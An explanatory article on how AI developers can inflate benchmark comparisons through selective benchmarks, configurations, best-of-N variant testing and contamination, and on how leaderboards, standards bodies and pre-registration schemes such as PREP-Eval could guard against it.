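# How AI evaluation standards bodies guard against manipulated benchmark comparisons

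## What a benchmark comparison is and who sets the rules for it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule for measuring AI systems. The tasks may be answering physics exam questions, fixing bugs in real software or doing small jobs on a computer desktop. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the system gets right. A benchmark comparison is a claim that one system scores higher than another on the same benchmark. AI companies publish such comparisons with almost every new model, typically in a table with one column for the new model and others for its rivals.

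These tables help to sell models. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed about 110 studies in *AI benchmarking* (2025) and noted that benchmarks often have commercial roots, which may discourage thorough self-critique. The company that draws up a table normally sells one of the models in it and can see the scores before choosing which to print. Standards bodies, which set shared rules for evaluation, could in principle remove that advantage by fixing the method of comparison in advance. They would have to fix many details, because a great many things can affect a score.

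### Why one model gets several scores

A program called the harness gives a language model each task in a benchmark, collects the answer and marks it. Some benchmarks test agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps. For these, the harness also supplies the tools and controls how much of the earlier work the model sees and when the run stops. Engineers often call this part of the harness the scaffold. The settings are the wording of the prompt, the temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of each word), the thinking budget and the number of attempts. All these choices about the harness and settings make up the configuration.

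The harness alone can greatly change a model's score. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, scored 63.7 on the general-knowledge test MMLU with one harness and 48.8 with another.

Even a simple multiple-choice test can be run in different ways. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the independent research group Epoch AI, compares four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Their prompts differ, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied prompts and temperatures for one open model, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%. Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference between the settings, because the test is small. For a score p on n questions, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is roughly √(p(1−p)/n), which is 3 points for a score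 of 77% on 198 questions.

With agents the differences can be much larger. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, the harness sold by its maker, Anthropic. On the standard harness, the six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another. Changing the harness could therefore shift a score by more than the gap between first place and sixth. By contrast, *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tested nine models on organising scattered information and found that the average effect of a harness stayed within 0.7 points, while the models' scores spanned 27.2 points. The two results are compatible, since Zhang and colleagues limit their argument to long tasks and models of similar strength, the kind of models that sales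 tables tend to compare.

The computer an agent runs on also affects its benchmark score. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), engineers kept the model, harness and tasks constant and varied only the memory and processing power available to the agent. The agent scored 6 points higher with the most resources than with the least.

Chance accounts for some of the rest, because a model that samples its words may answer the same question differently each time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and found that a single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The variation was smaller in *Jais 3* (2026), which reports three runs of each model on each benchmark. Almost 90% of its results varied by less than a point, and the unstable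 benchmarks tended to be the small ones.

A reader could allow for most of this if evaluators published their configurations, but they mostly don't. Batzner and colleagues assembled a collection of records covering 22,235 models and 31 reporting formats. On average, only 23% of a format's records include the temperature setting.

### The choices behind one comparison table

Google published more than most when it released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026. The comparison table in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) covers 13 benchmarks and six models: three from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. A separate methodology note, Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), gives the origin of the numbers. Sorted by who did the measuring, they look like this:

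| Benchmark | Score for Gemini 3.5 Flash | Scores for the Anthropic and OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| MCP Atlas, Finance Agent v2, GDPval-AA, Blueprint-Bench 2, ARC-AGI-2 | Outside leaderboard | Same leaderboard |
| MRCR v2 | Google | Google |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Google | Outside leaderboard |
| SWE-Bench Pro, OSWorld-Verified, Humanity's Last Exam | Google | Rivals' own reports |
| Toolathlon | The benchmark's authors | Rivals' own reports |
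| CharXiv Reasoning | Google | Google for GPT-5.5; Anthropic's reports for the Claude models |
| MMMU-Pro | Google | Google for Claude Opus 4.7; rivals' own reports for the others |

On six of the 13 benchmarks, one party supplied all the scores, and on the other seven the sources are mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for people who train models, warns against this mixing. It says the most common way to fool oneself is to measure one's own model carefully and compare it with a number that somebody else measured differently, and it recommends running both models through the identical evaluation. But the developer then controls the rival's configuration as well, whereas a copied score comes from a company that wanted its own model to look good. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists re-scoring competitors as a separate pitfall, alongside hand-picking competitors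 and hand-picking benchmarks.

Google also had to choose a harness. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, it reported only results from Terminus 2, the benchmark's default agent harness. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 76.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.2%. Google copied the GPT-5.5 figure from Terminal-Bench's leaderboard, which also lists that model at 83.4% with Codex CLI, OpenAI's own harness. Running every model with its maker's harness would have raised OpenAI's score by about 5 points, but it would not have raised every model's score. Gemini 3 Pro, an older Google model, scored 74.4% with Terminus 2 and 66.3% with Google's own Gemini CLI. Epoch AI considers it legitimate either to use a common harness to compare models or to use the leading products to find out what the best systems can do. On SWE-Bench Pro, Google ran its models with an internal version of its own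 harness, Antigravity.

Evaluators also choose which version of a benchmark to use. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, so a score on one version is a poor guide to a score on the other.

Google averaged five runs on SWE-Bench Pro and OSWorld-Verified and several trials on smaller benchmarks. Unless it noted otherwise, it counted a single attempt per task and used the default sampling settings for its own models. For rival models, it used scores at the maximum thinking setting where these existed and the best available scores otherwise. Eight cells of the table have a dash instead of a score. Three are in the row for MRCR v2 with a million tokens of text, which Google says is more than the rival models can process.

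None of this is evidence of manipulation. Any developer who compares models has to settle these questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash leads six of the table's 14 rows, including one with no score for a rival model. GPT-5.5 also leads six, and Claude Opus 4.7 leads two. A company trying to deceive readers would presumably have published a table more favorable to itself. But Gemini beats GPT-5.5 by only 0.1 points on CharXiv Reasoning and 0.9 on Toolathlon, and with margins this small, a different but equally defensible choice could have changed the winner.

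### Four kinds of manipulation

A developer who wants to win a comparison can choose favorable benchmarks, configurations, runs or model variants, or tune the model to the test.

Choosing which benchmarks to report is the easiest way to skew a comparison, since it requires no false statement. *GardenBench* (2026) describes how providers can publish the benchmarks on which their models do well and leave out the weaker results. They can choose rival models just as selectively. Outsiders find this selective reporting hard to recognise because developers also drop benchmarks for good reasons. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) observes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 came without scores on MMLU, where several leading models already exceed 90% and the test hardly separates them any more. It also cautions that a developer may omit a score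 for strategic reasons. Terminal-Bench 2.1 became dated within months. *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), from the independent evaluator Vals AI, shows top scores near 88% by October, and Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models.

Choosing the configuration means trying out prompts, harnesses or scoring rules and keeping whichever gives the best score. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that with open benchmarks a developer can do this in-house until the score is favourable. The developer can also lower a rival model's score by running it with a poor prompt or too little reasoning time.

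Developers who choose which run or variant to report exploit chance and the small differences between sibling models. The best-known case is Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) recounts that Meta tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models, and released the best. Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted that the published results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

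A fixed comparison method does little against tuning a model to the test, because the tuning happens before anyone runs the benchmark. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026), a study of speech recognition, defines this practice (colloquially "benchmaxxing") as achieving gains that come from quirks of the benchmark rather than from general improvement. The crudest form is contamination, where the training data contains test questions or close variants. Contamination can also be accidental, since developers gather training text from the same internet on which benchmarks appear. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports base models that reproduce complete test questions together with their reference answers.

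It is less clear than the anecdotes suggest how common the four practices are. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared nine benchmarks for which leading developers publish scores with ten for which they don't. It found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimise for the published benchmarks or report their scores strategically, though with so few benchmarks the analysis could easily have missed a modest effect. Epoch AI notes that developers' own scores on GPQA-Diamond match those from independent runs.

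Honest variation differs from selection made to win mostly in when the developer chooses its method. Suppose a developer publishes 55.4% rather than 45.9% because its customers use the harness that gave the higher figure, and it chose that harness beforehand. The figure is then a fair report of how the model performs in that harness. If the developer instead ran eight harnesses and kept the best result, it may publish the same number, and the reader can't tell the difference. Such selection always helps the developer, while honest variation hurts it about as often as it helps. Taking the maximum can still be honest if the rule is disclosed and applied to every model. Epoch AI does this when it combines results from many benchmarks, taking each model's highest score across thinking settings and providers. A developer that compares an undisclosed maximum for its own model with an ordinary score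 for a rival's meets neither condition.

### Three kinds of standards body

Somebody other than the seller would have to fix the method, then, and three kinds of organisation might do it.

Formal standards committees write documents by consensus. The one for AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are national standards institutes. Its standards bind companies only where a law, a regulator or a customer's contract requires them. They also tend to be general. MLCommons, which takes part in ISO's work on AI testing, says ISO standards set broad direction and qualitative requirements, which benchmarking organisations must then turn into precise metrics.

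Government institutes have more staff for testing but scarcely more power. The American one, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is part of the Department of Commerce and both publishes guidance and runs tests. In July 2026, Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reported on a new NIST programme that grades models on exclusive data. Within NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examines the most advanced models, often before release. CAISI announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, and all five major American developers take part, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Participation is voluntary, and the tests concern national security, not the accuracy of the tables in sales material. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports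 that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre, and that in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. The White House completed a framework for testing advanced models in August 2026, but that is also voluntary, and in September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government had not released it.

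Industry consortia set rules for their own benchmarks. MLCommons has more than 125 member organisations, and its benchmarks include AILuminate for the safety of AI systems and MLPerf for the speed of AI hardware and software. A company that wants an official result must agree by contract to follow the rules, but a company that submits nothing has no obligation to MLCommons.

Most of these bodies' rules are therefore voluntary, and a developer can publish a comparison without following any of them. None of the 13 benchmarks in Google's table comes from ISO, NIST or MLCommons. The only outside checks on the table came from the people who maintain the benchmarks and leaderboards. For example, the ARC Prize organisation verified the ARC-AGI-2 scores on a partly private set of puzzles.

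## How reporting only the best result inflates a score

Suppose a developer trains ten equally good variants of a model, runs each on the same benchmark and publishes only the highest score. That score is real, but it probably overstates the variant's ability, because every score depends partly on luck and the variant that comes first usually had good luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winning bidder tends to be the one who overestimated what the prize was worth.

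### How large the gain is

Let μ be the true accuracy that all N variants share, s the standard error of each score, and r the correlation between the scores of any two variants. The score of variant i is then

X_i = μ + s × (√r × Z₀ + √(1−r) × Z_i)

Here Z₀ is luck that all the variants share and Z_i is luck that belongs to variant i alone. Each is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Picking the highest score does nothing to Z₀, because it is the same for every variant. It only picks out the largest of the N separate draws. On average, the best score therefore exceeds μ by

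s × √(1−r) × e(N)

where e(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws.

Take a benchmark of 500 questions and variants that would get 70% right in the long run. Then s is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2.05 percentage points, and the expected gains in points are:

| Variants tested (N) | e(N) | Gain if r = 0 | Gain if r = 0.5 | Gain if r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
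| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 2.6 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few variants. Going from 27 to 100 adds only a point, even if the variants are uncorrelated. A longer test reduces the gain, but halving it takes four times as many questions. On a test of this size, a developer who tried two uncorrelated variants could expect to gain more than the 0.9 points by which Gemini 3.5 Flash beat GPT-5.5 on Toolathlon.

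### Why the scores of sibling models move together

Part of the luck in a benchmark score comes from which questions were chosen. If the 500 questions happen to suit a certain family of models, every variant in the family scores too high, but this shared luck doesn't add to the gain from picking the best variant. In the extreme case, two copies of a model that always give the same answers get the same score, so r is 1 and the gain is zero. The gain comes only from what differs between variants: the randomness in how each one samples its words, and the small differences in training that make one variant right and another wrong on a particular question.

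Yang and Chen measured these correlations on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of models that anyone can download. In 12 families of sibling models, the average correlation ranged from 0.66 to 0.86. They also trained their own variants of open models. Those made by ordinary fine-tuning (further training on example answers) had median correlations of 0.42 to 0.58. A family trained on preferences between answers, which changed the model much less, had a median of 0.81. In the 500-question example, the best of 27 variants would still gain 3.1 points at a correlation of 0.42 and 1.5 points at 0.86.

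Even when variants agree on most questions, their scores can differ enough for a developer to gain by reporting only the best. Yang and Chen describe five variants whose answers correlated at 0.90 across all the questions of two benchmarks, while their average scores on the two benchmarks correlated at only 0.46. The average weighted both benchmarks equally, so the smaller one, with 1,319 questions against 14,042, supplied 91% of the chance variation. The variants also agreed less on that benchmark. The correlation between average scores also depends on what is treated as random. It rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen used whole subjects in the larger benchmark as the random units instead of single questions.

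The same arithmetic applies when a developer searches over prompts for a single model. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for eleven open models on the MMLU-Pro benchmark. They found that the winning prompt's score can overstate its performance enough to change the conclusion about whether it beats the default prompt.

A winner's score can be inflated even when a leaderboard reports every entry, because the top place tends to go to a good model that was also lucky. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect for SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries and 500 tasks. They drew 5,000 random samples of 268 tasks, ranked the models on each, and measured how far the winner's score in a sample exceeded the same model's score on the full test. After adjusting for the smaller sample size, they estimated that the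 two leaders' tied score of 79.2% was overstated by 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score in 2025 were smaller than that. Across 14 benchmarks, the overstatement ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

Many leaderboard leads are too small to mean much, and hidden selection adds to the uncertainty. Yang and Chen examined 394 cases on the Open LLM Leaderboard in which a model ranked just above one from another provider. In 391 of them, the lead was within ordinary chance error, even before accounting for hidden variants.

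### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

On Chatbot Arena, where Meta tested its Llama 4 variants, users write their own prompts and vote for the better of two answers or declare a tie. The site turns these "battles" into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rate players from pairwise results. Each model has a strength β, and model i beats model j with probability 1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i)). The site finds the strengths that best fit the votes and converts them to Arena scores with the formula 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of battles against the other model, and a lead of 17 points to about 52%.

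The method works even if some pairs of models are never compared directly, but it assumes that the votes are a fair sample of how each model performs. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that private testing breaks this assumption. Many of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. In late 2024 they noticed that the site seldom showed Cohere's Aya Expanse model in battles. When they asked the operators about it, they learned that some providers were privately testing several variants.

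*The Leaderboard Illusion* covers about 2 million battles and 243 public models from 42 providers, mostly using public data and records that the site shares with providers. The operators remove private models from such data, so the researchers also collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025, asking the anonymous models in each one who they were. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all in the run-up to Llama 4, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that read images, bringing Meta's total to 43. They found none from academic laboratories. The counts are approximate because a model's account of its own origin can be wrong. According to the abstract of the paper's conference version, the provider with 27 variants made one model public, in second place.

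Singh and colleagues estimated the benefit of such testing by simulation. They gave a family of variants an average true score of 1200, let the variants differ in quality, generated battles and kept the best result. With 20 variants, the best score was about 50 points higher than that of a single submission. In another simulation, the weaker of two model families ranked higher because its developer could choose among several variants, while the stronger family's developer submitted only one.

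The researchers also tried this on the real site. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators they were identical. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Private testing also gives a developer more data. Providers that serve their own models receive every prompt users send to those models, so a provider with more variants on the site receives more prompts. Some models also appear far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of the battles in the sample, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%,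 while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download, though not under a fully open licence) together received 29.7%.

To measure how much Arena data helps, the researchers fine-tuned a small Cohere model on three mixtures of training examples. They tested each version against a small Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the time, compared with 42.7% for the version trained on 30% Arena data and 49.9% for the version trained on 70%. Scores on MMLU fell slightly. Repeated prompts may partly explain why past data is so useful, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

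Singh and colleagues' last criticism is that the site stops showing some models. The operators listed 47 models as retired, but they counted 205 that hardly appeared in battles any more. If users' prompts change after a model drops out, its old results no longer reflect how it would perform now. In a simulation with four models, removing one halfway through changed the final ranking.

### Which of the operators' objections hold

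LMArena, the site's operator (now called Arena), disputes most of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Its most important objection is to the size of the gain. LMArena ran its own simulation, based on real Arena data, and found a gain of about 11 points from testing 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the original simulation drew numbers from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen, and that the result depended entirely on that width. It also objects that the simulation mixed lucky scores with real differences in quality. LMArena considers helping a provider find its best model part of a benchmark's job.

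The operators were responding to a claim of a 100-point gain, but Singh and colleagues appear to have revised the simulation since. The paper's main text now gives a gain of 50 points for 20 variants, based on simulated battles and a Bradley-Terry fit, although a summary box still gives about 100 points for 10 variants.

LMArena's estimate of the gain from luck alone, 11 points, is close to the paper's 17.7. An Arena score based on n votes has a standard error of roughly 347/√n points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. Since e(50) is 2.25, the best of 50 identical variants should gain about 14 points, which is between the two estimates. The paper's appendix gives a higher figure because it replaces e(N) with √(2 ln N), which is an upper bound.

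The rest of the simulated gain comes from real differences between variants, and the operators are largely right about this part. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an illustrative value from the paper's appendix. The best of 50 would then score about 47 points above the average variant, with only about 4 of those points due to luck. The other 43 would reflect a real advantage with Arena's voters, which would remain as more people voted.

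The comparison is still unfair, because the 43 points measure how well a variant pleases Arena voters, and a developer with 50 attempts can search for that quality while a rival with one can't. The points are also useful to a buyer only if the company releases the variant it tested, which Meta didn't do with Llama 4, according to a statement from the site that Willison (2025) quotes.

LMArena also argues that any bias soon disappears because the site keeps collecting new votes. This is correct in the long run, but the speed depends on whether the site keeps the old votes. If it keeps 3,000 votes from a model's private test, 60% of the lucky gain remains after another 2,000 votes. Ordinary benchmarks lack this remedy. A developer can rerun the winning variant on the same 500 questions, but this only resamples its answers. The score still includes any luck in how well the questions suited that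 variant.

LMArena says the two identical copies' scores have overlapping confidence intervals and so differ by no more than ordinary noise, which is statistically sound. The intervals in the paper extend about 20 points either side of each score. If they are the usual 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But best-of-N selection exploits this noise. The experiment was meant to show that a provider can gain places by submitting the same model twice, and a gap due entirely to noise shows that well. The 38-point gap between the two versions of Aya-Vision-32B is about twice its standard error, so some of it is probably real.

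LMArena responds to the charge of unequal treatment by saying that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that the rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, did publish a policy that month. But LMArena also promised in its reply that a future version would "explicitly state" that every provider may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear. LMArena adds that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. This is weak evidence of equal access, because Cohere had tested none before its researchers learned of the practice and began their experiment.

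Singh and colleagues report that Arena data raised performance by up to 112%, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena correctly objects that this figure doesn't apply to Chatbot Arena, because it comes from ArenaHard, a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes. ArenaHard ranks models in nearly the same order as the Arena does, but a gain on one doesn't necessarily carry over in full to the other.

LMArena also says the researchers put the share of open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. The dispute is mostly about which models count as open. The paper gives 8.9% for models under fully open licences and 29.7% for open-weight models, for a total of 38.6%.

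LMArena says it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. According to its current rules, the score calculation also corrects for unequal sampling. This correction can keep the scores unbiased, but the companies whose models appear most still receive more prompts.

### What Arena allows now

Singh and colleagues proposed five changes. The table sets them against the current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

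| Proposed change | Arena's present rule |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant, with no withdrawals | Providers may withdraw an unreleased variant, and Arena shares its results with them privately. Tests of public models run to the end, and Arena publishes the score. |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Providers may test multiple variants, within the limits of Arena's system. |
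| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena has no quotas. It may retire a model for reasons such as a newer version or cheaper and better rivals. |
| Choose the pairs of models whose results are least certain | Public models typically have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments for the leaderboard's integrity and the users' experience. |
| List every model that the site removes | Arena keeps a public list of models retired from battles. |

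The operators have done more about sampling and removals than about private testing. A provider can still submit many variants under code names, see all the results and release the one that did best. The April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* has the same provisions. Arena tells users that the practice benefits them, because companies test many variations privately anyway and testing on the site lets the public influence which ones go forward.

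Arena's main new safeguard is to mark a model's score as preliminary if the company tested the model anonymously before release. The mark stays until enough fresh votes have come in. In its reply to the paper, LMArena had promised this mark only where a provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and had set the threshold at 2,000 fresh votes. The current rule covers every model tested anonymously before release, but Arena does not specify in the rule how many fresh votes are needed or whether it discards the earlier ones.

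The label matters most for models with few votes. Arena can report a score after 1,000 votes, when the standard error is about 11 points. The best of 27 identical variants would then score about 22 points too high on average. Next to each rank, Arena now also publishes a "rank spread", the range of places the model could hold given the confidence intervals of all the scores. This helps readers account for ordinary chance error, but the intervals don't adjust for other variants the model's maker tested, and the policy doesn't require anyone to disclose how many there were.

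### Why a rule has to cover the losing variants

A rule that only requires developers to report their best result truthfully can't prevent best-of-N selection. In the 500-question example, a developer that tested one variant and scored 74.1% has good evidence that the model's accuracy is near 74%. A developer that tested 27 equally good, uncorrelated variants and got the same score from the best one probably has a model that gets 70% right. Both can publish their full configuration and give an auditor the logs of the reported run, and the auditor would find nothing wrong.

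The auditor needs to know N, and the rule has to define what counts towards it. Meta's total is 27 without the image leaderboard and 43 with it. For Cohere, Singh and colleagues list four private variants on the main leaderboard and two on the image one, while LMArena counted nine over a longer period. If developers are allowed to leave out abandoned runs, earlier prompts or tests on a related leaderboard, they can make N almost as small as they like.

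The losing scores are even more useful than the count N, which leaves the reader to guess the correlation r. If the variants are equally good, the spread of all N scores estimates s × √(1−r), the quantity in the formula. A spread much wider than chance would produce suggests that the variants really differ and that part of the winner's lead is real.

One way to do without the count is to choose the winner on one set of questions and score it on another. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' method uses some of the questions to decide which prompts get the most weight, and the rest to measure how well those prompts do. The luck that helped a variant win on the first set doesn't help it on the second. But this works only if the developer gets just one attempt at the second set. If it can make ten attempts and publish the best result, the count is needed again.

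A declared count is also easy to falsify. Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboards ask for it together with a record of how the developer fixed its list of candidates before seeing any benchmark results. Their correction doesn't cover a developer that uses the scores to build and test new variants. Arena could count the variants itself and publish the number, since all of them pass through its system. With a benchmark that anyone can download, only the developer knows how many times it ran the test, so a standards body would have to obtain the list of planned runs before the results exist.

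## Registering the method before the evaluation

Medical researchers and psychologists already file such lists in advance, in a procedure called pre-registration. Before collecting any data, a team writes down its question, its method and how it will analyse the results, then uploads the document to a repository that records the date. When the team publishes its results, it links to the document so that readers can check the report against the plan. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same procedure for AI evaluations, where it is still rare. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) noted that AI research venues did not require it, although the NeurIPS conference held workshops on it in 2020 and 2021.

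A team that registers a plan may still depart from it or add analyses, as long as it discloses this in the report. Readers can then distinguish predictions from explanations the team came up with after seeing the data.

Someone outside the team should record the plan's date. Registries such as the Open Science Framework and AsPredicted record when a plan arrives and keep that version, which the team can keep private until it chooses to release it. Carro and colleagues also accept a version control system such as Git, which programmers use to track changes to files. But Git takes the date of a change from the author's own computer, so a company could backdate its plan. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) fixed their plan with a hash, a short code computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters a word. A hash shows that the file is unchanged, but it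 proves the date only if an outsider received the hash at the time. Even a reliable date can't show whether the company had already run the models in private.

### What the plan has to settle

A plan for comparing commercial models would need at least these fields:

| Field | What the company commits to |
|---|---|
| Versions | The exact version identifier of every model, since one product name can cover several versions |
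| Rivals | The rival models, by name or by a rule for choosing them |
| Benchmarks | Every benchmark, with its version, and which of them decides the claim |
| Configuration | Harness, prompts, sampling settings, tools, thinking budget and attempts, for rivals as well as for its own model |
| Runs | The number of runs per model and how they combine into one score |
| Metric | The scoring rule, the answer key and any software that judges answers |
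| Exclusions | The reasons for which it will drop a task or a run, such as a server failure |
| Test of difference | How large a lead has to be before it counts as a win |
| Publication | A date by which it will publish all the results, whoever wins |

Researchers have already registered several of these fields. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with five trials per model. Before the real runs, the researchers locked a file with the exact prompts, the criteria for passing each stage and the scripts that judge the answers, and they leave it unchanged even if they later find a flaw. After every call, their software compares the version identifier that the provider returns with the registered one and stops if the two differ. The researchers had less control over the configuration,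 since they asked for a temperature of 0 but had to accept the default where a provider didn't offer that setting.

Evaluators can't pick rivals by their scores if they register a rule for choosing models before those models are released. For *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers registered their protocol on AsPredicted on 25 March 2026. ("P-hacking" means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.) They committed to testing mid-tier conversational models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released after that date and that appeared on OpenRouter, a service offering many companies' models. They excluded "mini", "lite" and special-purpose versions. Six models qualified. The researchers used the first, Grok 4.20, for the main test and treated the other five as exploratory follow-ups.

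The test of whether two scores differ is easy to overlook. In the earlier 500-question example, each model's score has a standard error of 2.05 points. If the developer treats the scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is 2.05 × √2, or 2.9 points, and a lead must exceed 5.7 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. But both models answered the same questions, so the developer can also compare them question by question. If their answers correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the difference is only 2.05 points, and a lead of 4.0 points is enough. The second test is better, but a developer that has already seen the lead shouldn't choose between them, because a lead of 5 points would be significant only under the second.

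Using more benchmarks also raises the chance of a false win. If two equally good models are compared on 13 independent benchmarks, the number in Google's table, the chance that the developer's model gets a significant lead on at least one is 1 − 0.975¹³, or 28%. The plan therefore has to name the benchmark that decides the claim, or include a correction that requires stronger evidence when there are more tests.

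### Stating what would count against the claim

A company can register all these fields and still interpret the scores however it likes. One existing standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), addresses this gap for a different kind of benchmark. It sets out what AI developers should disclose when they test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The team consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

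To earn the minimum credit under one of STREAM's criteria, a developer must state in its model report which results or other evidence could have significantly changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also state whether it registered this interpretation beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of an invented developer that sends five conditions to the British and American government institutes before testing. One condition is that the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks. If at least three of the five conditions hold, the developer will move the model to a higher risk tier.

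The minimum requirement is weak because a developer can meet it after seeing the results. If its model scored 47%, the developer can announce that 50% would have been worrying. Registering beforehand prevents this, but the criterion requires a developer to state *whether* it registered, so on a literal reading, one that admits it didn't could also get full credit. McCaslin and colleagues also allow developers to change a registered interpretation if they acknowledge the change.

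A company making a sales comparison has the opposite incentive, since it wants a high score rather than a reassuringly low one. But it can easily apply the same criterion. Before the runs, the company would state how small a lead must be to count as a tie and at what point it will report that the rival won. The option of using a third party is useful here too, because a company may not want to reveal an unreleased model or its choice of rivals.

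### PREP-Eval from the first stage to the last

PREP-Eval is the most detailed proposal for how an AI evaluator should register a plan and report against it. Its ten authors include researchers from the Alan Turing Institute and staff of the European Commission's AI Office, who wrote in a personal capacity. They divide an evaluation into six phases:

| Phase | What the evaluators do | What happens to the plan |
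|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | State the purpose, the systems under test and the criteria for success | They write these into the plan |
| 2. Evaluation design | Choose the benchmarks or other methods and the analysis, and justify both | They add these |
| 3. Project plan | Complete the plan, circulate it for comment and register it (step 3.2) | The repository dates it |
| 4. Data collection | Set up the experiment, run pilot tests, then collect the full data | They may change it after the pilots |
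| 5. Data analysis | Take a first look at the data, then carry out the planned analysis and check it | They may change it after the first look |
| 6. Conclusions and review | Draw conclusions and file a final report (step 6.4) | They list and explain every deviation |

Carro and colleagues recommend at least two registrations, at steps 3.2 and 6.4. The first can be public or private, and evaluators may leave out sensitive details. Between the two, they can keep successive versions of the plan in a version control system.

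One of the six worked cases in *PREP-Eval* is close to a commercial comparison. A fictitious public authority uses face recognition system A to search recordings from airports and railway stations, and wants to know whether a newer system B is better. The authority has 18 weeks and $100,000. Its evaluators write the plan in the first week and register it on the authority's transparency portal. They then spend two weeks collecting comments from the police, transport authorities, civil rights organisations and outside experts before they gather the data.

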